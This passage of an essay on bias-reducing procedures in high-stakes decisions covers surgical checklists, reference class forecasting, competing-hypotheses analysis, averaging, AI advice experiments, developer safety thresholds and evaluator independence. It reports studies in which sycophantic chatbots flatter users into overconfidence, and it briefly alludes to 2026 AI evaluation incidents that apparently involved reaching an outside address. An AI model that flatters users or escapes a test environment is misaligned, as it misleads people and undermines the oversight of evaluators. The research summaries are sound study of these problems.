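*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths in Scotland fell by a relative 36.6% with the introduction of the checklist. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better health care in general is less likely to explain the fall. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and the other parts may have helped too.

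*Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) examined three meta-analyses of the WHO checklist. All three found fewer deaths and complications, but the paper rated confidence in their results as "critically low" because of flaws in the meta-analyses, including how they combined results and dealt with publication bias. Most of the underlying studies were also observational. The checklist probably reduces complications when staff use it fully. Its effect on deaths is less certain, and probably much smaller than the 2009 study suggested.

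Even so, these studies counted patient deaths and injuries, which no trial of debiasing training did. Checklists work best against omissions that people have already identified. A checklist item telling staff to try to reach an outside address might have prevented the 2026 AI evaluation incidents, but nobody could have written an item about lithium-7 before Castle Bravo.

### Estimates from past projects

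Planners usually estimate a project's cost by adding up the cost of its parts. The total tends to be too low because they can't include problems they haven't thought of. Reference class forecasting bases the estimate on what similar projects actually cost. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned it into a method for setting budgets.

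Flyvbjerg (2006) describes an early use of it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. In 2004 planners put the basic cost of a tram line in Edinburgh at £255 million. They added about 25% for things that might go wrong, which brought the total to £320 million. Reviewers then looked at the record of earlier rail projects. Half had overrun their budgets by 40% or less, and four fifths had overrun by 57% or less. The reviewers could therefore calculate:

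- a budget with a 50% chance of being enough: £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million
- a budget with an 80% chance of being enough: £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

The planners' allowance of 25% would not have covered even a typical overrun. Both of the new figures were also far too low. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million, even though it was shorter than the city had intended. It combined parts of two planned routes, so the comparison is inexact. A budget with an 80% chance of being enough should also fall short one time in five, so one overrun is weak evidence against the method.

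A broader test had more encouraging results. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used records of real projects to compare reference class forecasting with conventional methods, and found that it gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and duration. The study did not test whether managers who had these forecasts made better decisions. A manager who wants a project approved can still argue that it is unlike the past projects on which the forecast is based.

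The Good Judgment Project's training, which improved forecasts in the tournaments that Chang and colleagues studied, also taught people to start from comparable cases. This method is hardest to use for new technology, because people must decide what counts as comparable. Someone estimating how long it will take to make a new AI system safe could look at earlier AI models, new airliners or the first nuclear reactors, and would get very different answers. An optimist can choose the cases that give the shortest estimate. Choosing the cases before looking at how long they took would make this harder.

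### Comparing hypotheses in a table

Intelligence agencies have a procedure against confirmation bias called "analysis of competing hypotheses", which Richards Heuer developed for American analysts. It became more important after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons. A 2004 US law then required analysts to use structured techniques, and Heuer's is one of the best known.

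An analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst then removes evidence that doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart and adds up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

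Ignoring the positive ratings is meant to stop people from collecting support for a favourite idea, but it can also give strange results. In an example from *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The method ranks the second higher because it scores −1 and the first scores −2, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly favour the first.

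Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, learned the method in a half-day session and then used it, while the others worked however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and languages, and how common each of these characteristics was in every tribe.

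The correct answer depends heavily on the sizes of the tribes. The third column below shows the chances if all four tribes were the same size, and the last column uses their real sizes. Both treat the 12 facts as independent, as the researchers did.

| Tribe | Share of population | Chance if tribes were equal in size | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
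| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

An analyst who ignored population would think the man was most likely an Acanda, when that is the least likely answer. Heuer's method has no step for considering such background frequencies. Only 12% of the analysts who used the method took them into account, compared with 52% of those who didn't use it.

The method did not make the analysts more accurate. Of those who used it, 36% chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of the others. The analysts who used it often skipped steps. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis, as they had just learned to do, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table.

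The method did make analysts much better at judging which facts were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for analysts who didn't use the method. But those who rated the facts well were no more accurate in their conclusions, perhaps because the method then required them to discard half of what they had learned.

With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement. It also gave everyone the full list of hypotheses, so it could not measure whether the table gets an analyst to think of a second explanation, which may be how it helps most in real work. Dhami and colleagues doubt that a method which fails on a tidy problem would do better on a messy one. That is plausible but not certain, because people have more chances to overlook an alternative in a messy problem.

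*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) addressed part of this objection by using evidence from sources that varied in reliability. The method again gave no advantage over working without it. Agencies adopted the method because it seemed sensible, and nobody has yet shown that it makes their conclusions more accurate.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

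Another approach leaves each person's reasoning alone and combines the results. Suppose several engineers estimate how many weeks a safety test will take. They all trust the same optimistic supplier, which makes every estimate too low by an amount *b*. Each engineer also makes an individual error, unrelated to the others', with a standard deviation of *σ*. If *n* engineers average their estimates:

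Expected squared error = *b*² + *σ*²/*n*

If *b* is 10 weeks and *σ* is 20, one engineer's typical error, the square root of this figure, is about 22 weeks. Averaging three engineers' estimates reduces it to about 15, and averaging 25 reduces it to about 11. Adding more engineers never brings it below 10, because they all trusted the same supplier. Similarly, averaging a hundred estimates of the Castle Bravo bomb's yield would not have corrected its designers' shared assumption about lithium-7.

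The 50 analysts who judged the tribes also provide a test of averaging. Each analyst gave a probability for each of the four tribes. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% among analysts who used Heuer's method and 154% among the others. Their probabilities differed from the correct ones by an average of 23 percentage points. Adjusting each person's answers to add up to 100% reduced this error to 15 points, and then averaging everyone's answers reduced it to 9.

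Much of that last improvement required no knowledge. Averaging many random answers that add up to 100% also gets closer to the truth, because the average approaches 25% for each tribe. Answering 25% for every tribe would have given an error of 13.5 points. Even after the adjustment, the typical analyst did no better than that, but the group's average did. The analysts did have some knowledge, because their average ranked the tribes more accurately as the group grew, which did not happen with random answers.

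Averaging people's estimates is one of the easiest procedures to use. Most of the reduction in error in the analysts' probabilities came from averaging the first two or three people's estimates, so a small team can get much of the benefit. But the team has to collect the estimates before anyone speaks. If a senior manager gives a figure first, the others may anchor on it and all err in the same direction.

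### Advice from AI systems

An AI model can give a second opinion in seconds, and it has no career at stake. In several recent experiments that randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI help, the results depended heavily on the AI's advice and how people used it.

The most encouraging result comes from forecasting. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 991 people to make six forecasts with access to one of three AI assistants. One was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and another to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older model that made no predictions. Both newer assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group.

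Oddly, bad advice helped almost as much as good advice. One unusual question had a large effect on the results. Without it, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one, and people with the bad assistant still did better than the control group. Perhaps any reasonable number from a well-informed source helps someone who knows little about the subject, though the same advice might well harm an expert.

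*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from giving people AI models to help with medical decisions. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and said what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and were no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion. A model's test score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help people.

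Mistaken advice can mislead even people trained to expect it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. All could consult AI advice on six written cases. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. The training clearly did not protect the doctors fully, though the trial was small and doesn't show how untrained doctors would have done.

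Flattering advice is harder to notice because people like it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. A short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence after talking to the agreeable chatbot. Yet they thought that chatbot was unbiased and considered the one that challenged them highly biased.

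The same thing happens in private disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, report two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A manager who asks such a model to review a launch decision may just become more confident in the opinion they already held.

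A simple precaution is to write down a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested similar rules, such as making people decide first or wait for the advice. People followed wrong advice less often under these rules than when the system gave its answer with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. Companies that choose tools by how much their staff like them may therefore choose less effective ones.

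Most of these studies used models that developers have since replaced. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but people may check their advice less as a result. None of the experiments tested whether AI advice improves decisions by the people who run dangerous technology.

### Limits that AI developers set for themselves

AI developers face a version of the problem NASA had with its O-rings, where the limit on acceptable damage kept moving. Several AI companies have tried to avoid this by publishing thresholds in advance. Under a typical threshold, the company must add certain protections before releasing a model that can substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Staff then argue about whether the model has reached the threshold, rather than whether the danger matters now that a launch date is close.

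A threshold can change what a company does. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with such weapons. The rule required the company to show that the model was safe enough to release without those protections, whereas the Challenger engineers were expected to prove that a launch was unsafe. But nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without a written threshold, and a company is more likely to follow its rule when doing so requires little sacrifice.

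In its policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic also made the more demanding promise to pause developing more powerful models if it could not put the required protections in place. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

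There is a reasonable argument for the change. In a race, a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead, and nobody writing a policy in 2023 could have anticipated everything developers would learn by 2026. But a company that just wanted to keep going would make the same argument, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is sincere. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. Either way, the promise lasted only as long as the company wanted to keep it. NASA's launch constraint had the same weakness, since the manager it was supposed to restrain could waive it.

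A rule that nobody could change would be dangerous too, because some thresholds will turn out to be badly chosen. A better arrangement would let the company propose a change but require someone else to approve it, or impose a delay before it takes effect. California has taken a smaller step with a state law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can still rewrite it, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, which makes a convenient change more embarrassing.

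There is no good estimate of how much safety these thresholds provide. Only a few companies have them, each wrote its own, and the disasters they are meant to prevent have not happened. A company's avoiding disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that its thresholds work.

### Who chooses the outside evaluator

Outside evaluators have no product of their own to launch, but they usually need a developer's permission to test its product. The best evidence on whether this dependence matters comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting plants had to be audited, but they chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee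 from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the payment, the random assignment or the rechecking mattered most. But the auditors had similar skills under both systems, and their honesty depended on whom they had to please. A course on bias would probably have done little to change auditors who knew their readings were false.

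AI evaluation looks more like the old system in Gujarat. Developers mostly choose who tests their models, how long the testers have and what they may see, so even honest evaluators can miss problems they weren't asked to examine. When OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident, it limited them to one week of events, which left out most of the earlier warnings.

Nobody has run a comparable experiment with AI developers. It would be harder than the one in Gujarat, because experts disagree about which tests reveal a dangerous AI system, while a pollution reading is either above the limit or below it. A regulator could still borrow the main features of the Gujarat experiment by assigning evaluators, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

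### Written safety arguments

Some AI researchers want developers to write a safety case before releasing a powerful model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already have to produce them. A written argument lets reviewers find weak steps, such as an assumption that a test environment has no connection to the internet.

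A safety case can also suffer from confirmation bias, because its writers begin with the conclusion they need. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. In *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They had treated the work as paperwork and missed the dangers it was supposed to find.

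Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, has argued that safety analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. A company could have one team write the safety case and pay another to find flaws in it. This resembles the advice to "consider the opposite", but nobody has to remember to do it because it is the second team's job.

Leveson also points out that there is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Industries that use them usually also have strict regulators and experienced engineers, so their safety records don't isolate the effect of safety cases. Researchers could easily test part of this question by planting known faults in a set of AI safety cases, randomly assigning reviewers to different review methods, and counting how many faults each group finds and how many sound arguments it wrongly rejects.
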